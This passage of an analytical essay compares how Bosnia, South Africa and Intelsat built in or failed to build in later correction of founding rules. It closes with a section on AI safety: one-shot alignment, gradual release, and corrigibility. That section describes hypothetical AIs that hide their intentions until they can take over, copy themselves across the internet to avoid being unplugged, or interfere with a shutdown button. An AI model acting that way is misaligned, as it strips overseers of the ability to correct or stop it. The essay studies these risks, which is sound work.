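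Bosnia's own Constitutional Court did not use the article in that way. In two decisions in 2006 it held that the Convention did not outrank the constitution. Later that year it considered a complaint from Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniac from Republika Srpska who wanted to stand for the Presidency, but ruled that the restriction barring him was justified "at this moment". One of its judges, David Feldman, wrote that the justification was temporary but the time for change had not yet come. The constitution set no end date for the restriction, so the judges had to decide for themselves whether the country was ready for change.

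Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in December 2009 that it was unlawful discrimination. The judges accepted that the rules had served the aim of restoring peace. But they pointed to progress since 1995, such as the merger of the wartime armies into one small professional force, and to Bosnia's promises to reform its election law. They also found that a country could share power among the main groups without completely excluding everyone else.

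Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented, arguing that a distant court could not tell when hatreds had subsided and that the majority was risking a return to war for the sake of two men's right to stand for office. He was right that judges are badly placed to declare a transition over. But his warning applies less well to the actual ruling, because the majority said that Bosnia could keep power-sharing instead of moving to simple majority rule.

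The court has since ruled against Bosnia in several similar cases, including those of Azra Zornić (2014), who declared herself simply a citizen, and Pilav (2016). In 2025 it rejected a complaint from Slaven Kovačević, who objected as a voter that the rules kept him from choosing the candidates he wanted. It found that he had abused the right of application and had not shown that the rules harmed him directly enough. In February 2026 the court ruled that Bosnia had discriminated by keeping "Others" out of leadership posts in parliament, according to Law and Pluralism's *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026) reports that on the same day the court dismissed two challenges to the wider political system, including the role of the House of Peoples. The court has repeatedly objected to the exclusions but has not ruled against the vetoes.

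By December 2026, almost seventeen years after the ruling in favour of Sejdić and Finci, Bosnia had still not changed the rules. In November a Bosniac, a Croat and a Serb again took office as its Presidency, as ABC Color's *Asume funciones la presidencia tripartita de Bosnia-Herzegovina elegida en octubre* (2026) reports.

### Why nobody has repaired the rules

Bosnia's formal amendment rule looks less demanding than the American one, because the Entities do not have to ratify an amendment. It needs two thirds of those voting in the House of Representatives, but it must also pass the House of Peoples, where each people has a veto. Parliament has amended the constitution once, in 2009, to settle the status of the Brčko district. A broader package fell two votes short in the House of Representatives in 2006. Some of the votes against it came from a party that wanted deeper reform and thought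 the package would preserve too much of the Dayton system.

Few politicians now defend the exclusion of Roma and Jews for its own sake, but reform has stalled because it has become tied to a dispute over Croat representation. In the Federation, a voter may choose either the Bosniac or the Croat member of the Presidency, so Bosniac voters, who are far more numerous, can decide who represents the Croats. The main Croat party wants a guarantee that Croats will choose their own member. *Šesnaest godina političkog ping-ponga*, an analysis in the newspaper Dnevni avaz, describes how Croat demands have dominated the talks prompted by the 2009 judgment. Serb parties have little interest in the subject because Republika Srpska already chooses its own member.

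The newspaper adds that some politicians benefit from leaving the problem unsolved. Croat nationalists can campaign on their people's lack of proper representation, and Željko Komšić, whom Bosniac voters repeatedly elected to the Croat seat, could campaign as the defender of citizenship against ethnic division. The people excluded from office have few votes and no veto to bargain with. The rule remains because the protected groups can demand something in return for changing it, even though a court has condemned it many times and removing it would threaten nobody's security.

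### South Africa's two stages

In the early 1990s, South Africa's white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly, since unelected negotiators had no mandate. The governing National Party feared that the ANC would win the election and then write whatever it liked. The two sides agreed that the negotiators would write an interim constitution and an elected parliament would then write the final one within two years, following principles that the negotiators had fixed in advance.

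South Africa's Parliament passed the interim constitution in December 1993. It took effect on 27 April 1994, when voting began across the country in the first election open to all races. In its final form, it contained 34 binding principles that required equal citizenship, a ban on racial discrimination, independent courts, protection of all universally accepted fundamental rights, and provincial powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim constitution. No majority in Parliament could amend the principles. Unlike the Honduran term limit, they bound only the people drafting the final constitution. Once the new Constitutional Court had certified that constitution, nobody could challenge it under the principles.

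Power-sharing in the cabinet also had an end date, 30 April 1999. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of the ministries, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president. The ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82, and the Inkatha Freedom Party, whose support came mainly from Zulu voters, 43. All three joined the government, and F. W. de Klerk, the last white president, became one of Nelson Mandela's deputies. His party had no veto. The cabinet had to respect the "consensus-seeking spirit" of a national unity government, but it also had to govern effectively. One of the 34 principles required the drafters to keep this system until the end date.

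Joe Slovo, a leader of the ANC-allied South African Communist Party, had proposed such "sunset clauses" in 1992. He argued that the ANC could share power for a few years in exchange for a peaceful handover. The National Party had wanted permanent power-sharing. It left the cabinet in mid-1996, nearly three years early, after the final constitution did not extend compulsory power-sharing beyond 1999. The case is therefore weaker evidence for expiry dates than it might seem, because the end date never had to force out an unwilling partner.

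The negotiators had also planned for deadlock. The two houses of parliament, sitting together as the Constitutional Assembly, needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the final constitution. If they failed, a panel of experts would suggest changes. Voters could then approve a text by 60 percent in a referendum, and if they did not, they would elect a new assembly. These deadlock procedures were not needed, because the assembly adopted a text on 8 May 1996 by 421 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions.

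On 6 September the Constitutional Court refused to certify the text. The judges found that most of it complied with the principles but listed several defects. It did not adequately protect the bill of rights from amendment, or secure the independence of the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, and the Auditor-General. It also shielded a labour law from constitutional review and left the provinces with substantially less power than before. The assembly passed a revised version in October. The court certified it on 4 December, and it came into force in February 1997.

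Correcting these mistakes took about three months because the drafters were still at work and nobody yet held an office that depended on the faulty clauses. Independent review before adoption is a form of design-stage caution that Bosnia's constitution did not get. But the judges could test the text only against the principles, so if the negotiators had written an ethnic exclusion into them, the court would have had to enforce it.

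The settlement has permanent safeguards too, and the court's ruling strengthened some of them. Changing the bill of rights now requires the support of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. In 2021 the ANC tried to amend the property clause so that the state could take land without compensation in some cases, but it won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. Supporters of the amendment saw the clause as protecting the results of apartheid, while many opponents saw it as protecting everyone's property. Despite the threshold, parliament had amended the constitution eighteen times by 2023.

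### Did the end date make the difference?

The design explanation is that South Africa's group protection would end by default, while Bosnia's would continue until everyone agreed to end it. Bosnia's drafters did set time limits on other provisions. They gave the first members of the Presidency two-year terms instead of four, and barred the central bank for six years from creating money to lend. They also allowed parliament, after five years, to change how the Constitutional Court's three foreign judges are chosen, but did not require it to, and foreign judges still sit there. According to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*, Republika Srpska's assembly has demanded that they leave.

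The balance of power may explain both the designs and the outcomes. In 1995 each of Bosnia's three peoples had an army and held territory, and Serbs and Croats had support from neighbouring states. None could expect to win every national election. Serbs and Croats might well have refused to sign an agreement that ended their vetoes on a set date, with little assurance about what would follow.

In South Africa, both sides expected the ANC to win. Whites were about 13 percent of the population and lived across the whole country, so they could neither hope to govern again through elections nor easily secede. Their government still controlled the army and police, so it could demand a gradual handover but probably not a permanent veto. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between 1990 and 1994, but the country avoided a full civil war. The ANC's large majority later made it easier to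 replace the temporary arrangements.

Two cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because Bosnia and South Africa differed in power-sharing design, experience of war, balance of power, leadership, and whether an elected assembly wrote the constitution. A country with Bosnia's balance of power and an end date for power-sharing, as South Africa had, would be a better test.

Bosnia's budget process gives a hint of how an end date for its power-sharing rules might have worked. Parliament must pass a budget every year, and if it fails, the previous year's budget continues provisionally. According to the High Representative's 2026 report, only five budgets passed on time in 25 years, and parties that want a weaker state use the delay to deprive its institutions of money. If the power-sharing rules had expired in 2005, the same parties might have let them lapse and left the country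 without a lawful Presidency. An end date needs a fallback that no side prefers to agreement. South Africa's negotiators provided one, but it may have been acceptable only because everyone already knew roughly who would win.

### A corrector from outside

The Dayton agreement also created the post of High Representative, an international official who oversees the agreement's civilian side. The Peace Implementation Council, an informal group of states, chooses the High Representative. At a 1997 meeting in Bonn, the council endorsed a broad reading of the post's authority, and High Representatives have since imposed laws and dismissed elected officials.

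Some of these decisions helped. In 1998 the High Representative imposed common car licence plates that did not reveal where a driver came from, which made it safer to cross between the Entities. In 2022 a later High Representative, Christian Schmidt, guaranteed temporary funding for state institutions when parliament passed no budget. The Venice Commission judged in 2005 that the political system had more or less worked only because of the High Representative, and that this arrangement could not continue.

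Yet High Representatives have never removed the ethnic exclusions, because they hold that their powers do not cover the national constitution. In 1996 the High Representative proposed to use those powers to correct a typing error in it, a reference to the wrong article. The American secretary of state replied that they did not extend to the constitution. The High Representative then published a corrected version without any formal decision. High Representatives have rewritten the constitutions of the two Entities, but have left the national one to Bosnia's parliament.

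Voters cannot remove a High Representative, so every use of the office's powers is hard to defend as democratic. Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of the Presidency, blamed imposed decisions for disorder when she began her new term in November 2026, as 24 Chasa's *Новите членове на Президентството на Босна и Херцеговина встъпиха в длъжност* reports. Even the EU, an ally of the office, distanced itself when Schmidt changed the Federation's constitution and the country's election law on election day in October 2022. Its mission said that the decision was his alone and that such powers should be a last resort, according to TRT Global's *EU se oglasio povodom odluke o izmjenama Izbornog zakona BiH*.

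An outside corrector may also make local leaders less willing to compromise, since they can leave unpopular decisions to someone else. Schmidt wrote in his 2026 report that foreign governments had recently held back to give local leaders room, but that those leaders had made no major breakthrough. This could mean that Bosnia still needs an overseer, or that three decades of oversight have weakened its leaders' habit of settling things themselves.

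The power also depends on continued agreement among foreign governments. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, of defying the High Representative's decisions, and election officials removed him from office, as PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, records. Less than a year later Schmidt announced his resignation, under American pressure according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Schmidt-Rücktritt* (2026). The United States and European governments backed different successors. The council aimed to finish the appointment by 14 July, but in early December Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, was still only acting High Representative. An analyst quoted in European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić* (2026) said that Crishock could use executive powers only to defend earlier decisions or the peace agreement, and only with the explicit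 support of the governments behind him. Russia rejects the office altogether, and Guterres (2025), in *Letter dated 1 May 2025 from the Secretary-General*, noted that not all members of the UN Security Council acknowledge the High Representative.

Bosnia has had other outside help. A European court identified the error, the EU offered the prospect of membership as a reward for fixing it, and European troops kept the peace, but the exclusions survived. A singleton would have no foreign court, no union to join and no other governments to send an overseer. Its founders could give an internal official the power to strike down laws and dismiss leaders, but that official would depend on the singleton for money, staff and enforcement, and nobody outside could make its leaders obey a ruling they ignored.

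## Intelsat, an interim arrangement that was renegotiated

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries formed a consortium, later known as Intelsat, to own and run a single world system of communications satellites. An American company managed the system and cast a majority of the votes. The founding agreement was explicitly temporary, and in 1973 the members replaced it with one that ended the American majority, even though nobody outside Intelsat could make the United States give up control. In Bosnia, by contrast, a court and an international overseer pressed politicians to change the rules, without success.

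### How one country kept control

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company mandated to build a global system with other countries. By early 1964 only the United States had launched communications satellites. According to MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, their paper, proposes Intelsat as a pattern for an AGI project.

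American officials did not expect this advantage to last. In a position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964, included in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" during the system's early years. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps as a condition of letting Comsat manage the interim one. The final deal similarly gave the United States control of the early decisions in return for a commitment to renegotiate.

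Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each member's share of the costs, called its quota, was also its share of the votes on the governing committee. Negotiators set the quotas mainly from forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Soviet officials, whom the Americans briefed in Geneva in June 1964, objected that this gave too little weight to television.

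The American quota was 61.0 percent, the figure needed for the quotas in the treaty to add up to 100. MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1, probably by swapping two digits. New members would reduce every founder's quota in proportion, but the new members' original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6 percent (MacAskill and Hadshar give 50.5).

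| Members | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers held the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States held more than half the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone as long as enough other members attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including those on satellite choice, budgets, large contracts, launches and Comsat's pay as manager. For these, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points.

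At the start, important decisions needed 73.5 percent of the vote. The other members had only 39 percent between them, so they could not pass one without the United States. Even with Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States had only 69.5 percent, so it also needed the support of some Europeans.

This would have let the Europeans, voting together, stop the whole programme. The negotiators therefore reduced the margin to 8.5 points for certain decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches if 60 days passed without agreement. These decisions were needed to get the system working on schedule. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent. The Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with the United States.

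MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the 12.5-point margin made some European votes necessary, but on the treaty's figures this was true only while there were few new members. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could reach the margin with their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan. It still needed allies, and in practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. Members could also leave on three months' notice, and they did not have to contribute to capital costs beyond the planned $200 million.

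### A duty to hold talks

The agreement required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The committee's report had to represent "all shades of opinion" and consider whether to create an organisation with its own international staff, which could have replaced Comsat as manager. The US government then had to convene a conference within three months. The UN Charter imposed no such duty, and its review conference never met.

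The founders also fixed some principles in advance, as South Africa's negotiators later did. The permanent arrangements had to serve the same aims as the interim ones, including access for all countries without discrimination. They had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and they had to protect members' existing investments. They also had to give every party an opportunity to help set general policy. This last principle mattered most to small members, because only those with at least 1.5 percent of the quotas, alone or as a group, had a seat on the interim committee.

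Countries that were not founders could also appeal to these commitments. At the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference (1969), for example, Malaysia's delegate strongly endorsed the principles in the interim agreement's preamble.

But the interim agreement had no expiry date. It would stay in force until a new agreement replaced it, and the parties only had to "seek to ensure" that this happened by 1 January 1970. The satellites would keep working under the old rules, which avoided the gap in authority that Madison feared from Jefferson's plan. If the talks failed, the United States would also keep its majority and Comsat would keep its role. MacAskill and Hadshar report that American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

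### The conferences of 1969 to 1971

The committee finished its report in December 1968, and the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *List of Documents* (1969) includes it among the papers for the first conference, which opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The United States had already proposed, in October 1967, capping any member's vote at 50 percent and requiring two thirds of the votes for every substantive decision. A member with half the votes could still have blocked any such decision. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, the United States also wanted an annual assembly of all members, which would have a fairly minor role, and wanted Comsat to remain manager "at least for the present".

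The American delegation also considered what to do about members that refused to join the new agreement. A draft circulated by English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, argued that the new arrangements could take effect without them if they received a fair financial settlement. No single small member could then hold up the others, as any state could under the Articles of Confederation.

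The first conference ended in March without an agreed text, and a preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow the proposals. At a second conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis for a draft. The United States had insisted on including both countries in the 1964 talks as a counterweight to Europe. A working group spent the rest of 1970 on the draft. The final conference opened in April 1971. Delegates needed a two-thirds majority to change the parts still in dispute, and they agreed on a text in May.

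Governments began signing the new treaty on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim agreement. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that the treaty needed the consent of two thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so the treaty could not take effect without it. The treaty entered into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target date, and the United States kept its majority until then.

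### What the members changed

The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (DIPublico, 1971), based votes on each member's use of the satellites but capped any one governor's share at 40 percent. If a member's use entitled it to more, the other governors divided the excess equally.

The cap alone would not have ended the American veto. Substantive decisions needed at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 percent could still block them. But under the treaty, a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of how many votes they held. On a board of 20 governors, 17 could overrule the United States and two allies. MacAskill and Hadshar emphasise the 40 percent cap, but this second rule was at least as important.

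The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties in which every country had one vote. Although the treaty calls it the principal organ, most of its powers were advisory. Its stronger powers included deciding on amendments and choosing the structure of the permanent management.

Comsat's management contract was to end in February 1979, six years after the treaty took effect. The board had to study the alternatives and report within four years, and the Assembly had to choose a structure within five. A Director General would take charge by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract. This second interim arrangement had a better default than the first, because Comsat's contract would run out even if the members did nothing. Comsat's term did end in 1979, but the Director General had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still hope for some of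 the business.

The members also accepted that there might be satellite systems outside Intelsat. The interim treaty had stated a wish for a single global system but had not banned regional ones, although MacAskill and Hadshar write that the interim agreements disallowed them. The obstacle was more practical: Western countries depended on American rockets, and from 1965 American policy prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States.

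Under the 1971 treaty, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly about technical interference and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to respond, and its findings were only recommendations. Delegations disagreed about what counted as a negative finding. According to a letter published by the State Department, some thought it required a two-thirds vote against the proposed system, while the United States and others thought failure to win two thirds in favour was enough. The difference mattered to the Europeans because the United States had given them preliminary assurances about how it would act after a negative finding.

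Competition eventually did more than any of these rules to reduce Intelsat's dominance. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and the United States did so in 1974. Regional systems followed in the 1980s, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and Intelsat lost its ordinary telephone business to cables during the 1990s.

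Intelsat had to charge every country the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that this was one reason rich countries stopped supporting the organisation. The United States also had less interest in using satellites to win over developing countries once the Cold War was over. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, by which time users had other ways to communicate.

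### Why the United States accepted less

The duty to convene a conference put reform on the agenda at a fixed time, and the principles gave other members grounds to reject a plan that excluded them from making policy. But the United States could have met both obligations and still refused the final terms, so other considerations must have made agreement more attractive to it than keeping the interim rules.

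MacAskill and Hadshar write that the United States lost its dominant position "as it expected to". The American papers support only the weaker claim that officials foresaw some loss of influence, but not one this large. In 1964 they expected to make concessions later, but in 1969 they still wanted a 50 percent cap and Comsat as manager.

The United States needed other countries to take part. A global telephone system is of little use without ground stations abroad, and foreign governments had to build them or let Americans build them. It also wanted to show developing countries that it would share the benefits of space, in competition with the Soviet Union, which proposed a rival system in 1968. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *United States of America Contributions to the Growth of Communications Satellite Technology* (1968), a draft White House staff report, shows membership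 growing from 19 in 1964 to 60 in 1968. It also lists about $36 million in American government loans for ground stations in seven countries. If many of these members had left in protest, the United States would have kept its majority but lost much of what it wanted from the system.

The members' prospects of building their own satellites were also improving. In 1968 the committee approved a $72 million contract with Hughes, an American manufacturer, for a new generation of satellites, and at least $19.4 million of the work was to go to firms in other member countries. This gave those firms experience but did not yet give their governments much independence. MacAskill and Hadshar list free access to inventions among the benefits of membership, but the 1964 agreements allowed royalty-free use only for Intelsat's own equipment and excluded rockets. Europe had no communications satellite of its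 own until 1974 and no launcher until Ariane in 1979, so in 1971 European governments could threaten to compete in the future more credibly than they could threaten to leave immediately.

Control also mattered less to the United States by then. Its main early aim was a system of satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator and can serve remote countries with cheaper ground stations. The committee chose this orbit for basic global coverage in 1966, and Intelsat achieved that coverage in 1969. Later votes could not undo this. A UN Security Council veto does not lose its value in this way, because its holder may need it in any future war.

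One case cannot show which of these conditions was essential. The treaty obligation to hold talks probably affected their timing more than what the United States accepted, since the interim rules would have continued if the United States had refused. If it had needed its partners less, or had expected its technical lead to grow, the same obligation might have led to years of talks without a new agreement.

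### Keeping military systems separate

The United States could give up control of Intelsat without endangering its security. The 1971 treaty did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security, and the armed forces had their own systems. The United States also kept control of its rockets, whose technology was also used in long-range missiles. By contrast, the Baruch Plan would eventually have required the United States to give up its atomic bombs.

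This separation was not inevitable. In early 1964 the Pentagon was negotiating to use Comsat's planned satellites for military communications, and one design would have given it about half of the capacity. According to the State Department documents, European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria said they could not join a system if half of it served the American military. Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on military operations, urged President Johnson to build a separate military system instead. If the Pentagon had come to depend on Intelsat, American negotiators would have had a much stronger reason in 1971 to reject any rule that let other countries outvote the United States.

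## AI systems and safeguards built before release

Intelsat's members could renegotiate their agreement, but nobody could repair a satellite in geostationary orbit in the 1960s, so engineers had to find faults before launch and build in backup parts. Some AI researchers think developers should treat advanced AI the same way, because a powerful enough system might prevent anyone from correcting it. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a superintelligent machine, so advice about designing such a machine may also help the founders of dominant institutions.

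### Machines beyond the reach of repair

NASA put the Hubble telescope in a low orbit that astronauts could reach. After its launch in 1990, astronomers found that the manufacturer had ground the main mirror to slightly the wrong shape, and in 1993 a shuttle crew installed optics that compensated for the error. The James Webb telescope works about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, too far for a crew to visit. Before its launch in 2021, engineers spent years testing whether its mirror and sunshield would unfold properly. A mirror error like Hubble's would have done far more damage on Webb, so it made sense to spend more on preventing one.

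Engineers can also arrange for remote repairs, but the means of repair may fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive new software from Earth by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An institution can fail in the same way if a bad amendment disables the courts or elections that would have reversed it.

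Another of his examples is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. A valve probably leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour during the 11-month flight, causing an explosion. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But they could not reproduce 11 months of weightless flight on the ground.

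### A procedure instead of a list of values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal programmers should give a machine that might become powerful enough to reshape the world. He proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He rejected giving it a list of moral principles.

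If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly believing that it holds the diamond when box B does, giving him box A would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to distinguish what people ask for from what they want, for everyone alive and on much harder questions. It would predict how people's wishes would change if they had better information, more time to think, and contact with one another. It would also consider their wish to be better people. If Fred wanted to kill someone out of hatred but hoped to outgrow his hatred, the machine would not count the killing as something he wanted.

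The machine would then look for agreement among these predicted wishes. A strong and settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Where the machine could not predict what people would want, it would leave their options open.

Yudkowsky preferred a procedure to a fixed list of values mainly because the programmers might be wrong about morality. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some common practice of today may look just as bad to later generations. A fixed list would give those generations no way to correct the mistake. It would also be incomplete. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that a machine that served only ten of them might protect people from harm while taking away their liberty.

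Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the machine. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building one and sincerely feared making a mistake, and asked what advice he would give them. Neither side could expect the other to adopt its values, but each might advise the other to distrust its present opinions and include everyone in the procedure. He concluded that he should follow the same advice.

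The procedure also had to avoid steps that nobody could reverse. Yudkowsky considered a machine that served each person's wishes separately. He thought a collective procedure could later give individuals that kind of control, whereas separate individuals could not change the rules governing how they affected one another. He left out a bill of rights for a similar reason, guessing that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

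He changed his mind about one of his safeguards, a rule that the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Two days after proposing it, he worried that such rules would make the original design too hard to replace, because people who have to compromise on everything would also have to compromise on how to stop compromising. Article 108 of the UN Charter creates a similar difficulty because it applies to its own amendment.

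Yudkowsky wanted the machine to fail visibly and harmlessly. If it could not predict people's wishes with enough confidence, it should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge could stop a catastrophe but could also stop moral progress, since even an abolitionist of 1800 might have been horrified by parts of American life in 2000.

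He allowed the programmers to stop the machine but not to adjust it until they liked the result, because then they would be ruling everyone else. He suggested giving them about three attempts, because people who try enough versions are in effect choosing the outcome. Eventually they would set the machine running with no special role for themselves, and all later correction would have to come through the procedure.

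This leaves a weakness like Viking 1's. The machine would use its predictions of people's wishes both to act and to look for its own mistakes, so if it predicted badly, it might also miss the objections that should have stopped it. Yudkowsky did not explain how to build the machine, and said he might abandon the idea within a year.

He also admitted that 80 percent of people might turn out to want to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He would not prohibit this in advance, because that would impose his own judgment on humanity. His reason is stronger for a machine that could discover people's considered wishes than for an elected assembly, which cannot. Founders of an institution therefore have a better case for entrenching a few rights than he had.

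### The argument from having one try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide AI development into two periods. In the first, "Before", an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, "After", it could kill everyone, so it must never try. On the book's companion page, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that developers have to align the AI, meaning give it goals that are safe for people, before it becomes that powerful, and that the alignment then has to hold under conditions nobody could test thoroughly.

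They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His friends could first try him as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI may likewise behave well while people can correct it and differently once they cannot. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives one reason there might be no second chance: a misaligned system could copy itself across the internet, and then nobody could unplug it.

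The argument does not require a sudden takeover, and it is compatible with developers learning from weaker systems. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to apply the lessons of the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to send troops. In 1940 the Germans came through the forest and France fell. French soldiers could learn from each engagement they fought, but they could not go back to 1929 and extend the line.

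Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, even with larger safety margins. Spacecraft engineers start with a design that ought to work for reasons they understand, then add precautions against surprises. If asked to make a contagious virus that stopped people from ageing, they would refuse, because no existing theory describes what such a virus would look like. For institutions, the equivalent advice would be to delay founding a world authority until people understood much better how one would behave.

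This advice depends on two separate claims. The first is that people would have almost no chance of correcting a serious error after a certain point. The second is that safe tests reveal little about how a system will behave beyond that point, so the probability of error stays high. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that careful testing could make a failure unlikely.

### Trial, error and gradual release

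The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against relying on prevention in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. Like Collingridge, he doubted that people could foresee most of the harm from new technologies. Societies that spend heavily on guarding against the wrong dangers have less left to deal with the ones that occur.

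Wildavsky also objected to "trial without error", the demand that people prove something safe before they try it. He thought this would block many discoveries that make life safer, since people learn about both dangers and benefits through use. One chapter is about whether adding safety devices can make a nuclear plant more dangerous by making it more complicated.

Wildavsky still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Dangers that people can neither predict nor survive are a harder problem. He discussed the philosopher Robert Goodin's objection that learning by trial and error is appropriate only if there is good reason to expect the errors to be small. He replied that running many small trials in different places helps to keep them small. That works for medicines and farming methods, but it is harder to see how it would work for a single world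 authority.

AI developers have made a similar case for releasing their systems gradually. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and governments time to adapt and let developers learn from real use. It added that it might change this policy if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defends gradual learning in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He argues that AI improves continuously and overtakes people at different skills at different times, so no single day will separate safe systems from dangerous ones. He also expects people to have better AI to help them with defence and safety research. He expects increasingly large accidents long before any system could kill everyone, which would give developers "more than one chance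 to get it right". He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares dwell on reactor accidents and lost spacecraft without mentioning the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

One commenter on the essay argues that even if progress is continuous, safety methods must still work after failure becomes fatal. Another replies that a change of conditions may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is a fair point about most machines, but gaining the ability to take over would give a misaligned AI a new reason to act. The change is therefore more worrying for a system that can plan ahead and recognise a test.

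Much therefore depends on whether a misaligned system would reveal itself early. One commenter supposes that any AI above a certain level of ability can hide its intentions, and that an AI would have to be far more capable than that to take over. In that case, researchers could observe scheming only in weaker systems, but would need methods that also worked on the strongest. Barak finds it implausible that a model would develop secret aims and then wait for a model several generations later to act on them. If he is right, gradual release lets developers learn from many serious errors while the harm is still tolerable. Otherwise, even a long record of good behaviour is only weak evidence that a system is aligned.

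Even visible failures help only if people fix their causes. Other commenters complain that developers patch individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. Barak concedes that people might explain the warnings away.

Gradual release can also make later correction harder. Developers may learn from each release, but each one also adds another system that would be hard to switch off. Barak himself expects AI to become deeply integrated into infrastructure, and accepts that if all the systems then turned malicious together, they could cause an extinction-level disaster.

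### Building a system that accepts correction

Corrigibility means designing an AI to accept correction from the people responsible for it. This is a precaution taken at the design stage to keep later correction possible. Yudkowsky recognised in 2004 that a machine with a fixed goal would resist changes to that goal, because it would be less likely to achieve the goal if its future self pursued a different one.

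*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, examines the problem using the example of a shutdown button. Suppose a system expects to score 10 by continuing its work and 4 by shutting down when someone presses the button. The system then has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down scored 12, it would have a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. Designers could add 6 to the original shutdown score so that the system expects 10 either way. The system would then have no reason to interfere with the button, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working, and it might build a successor without one. The paper does not offer a complete solution.

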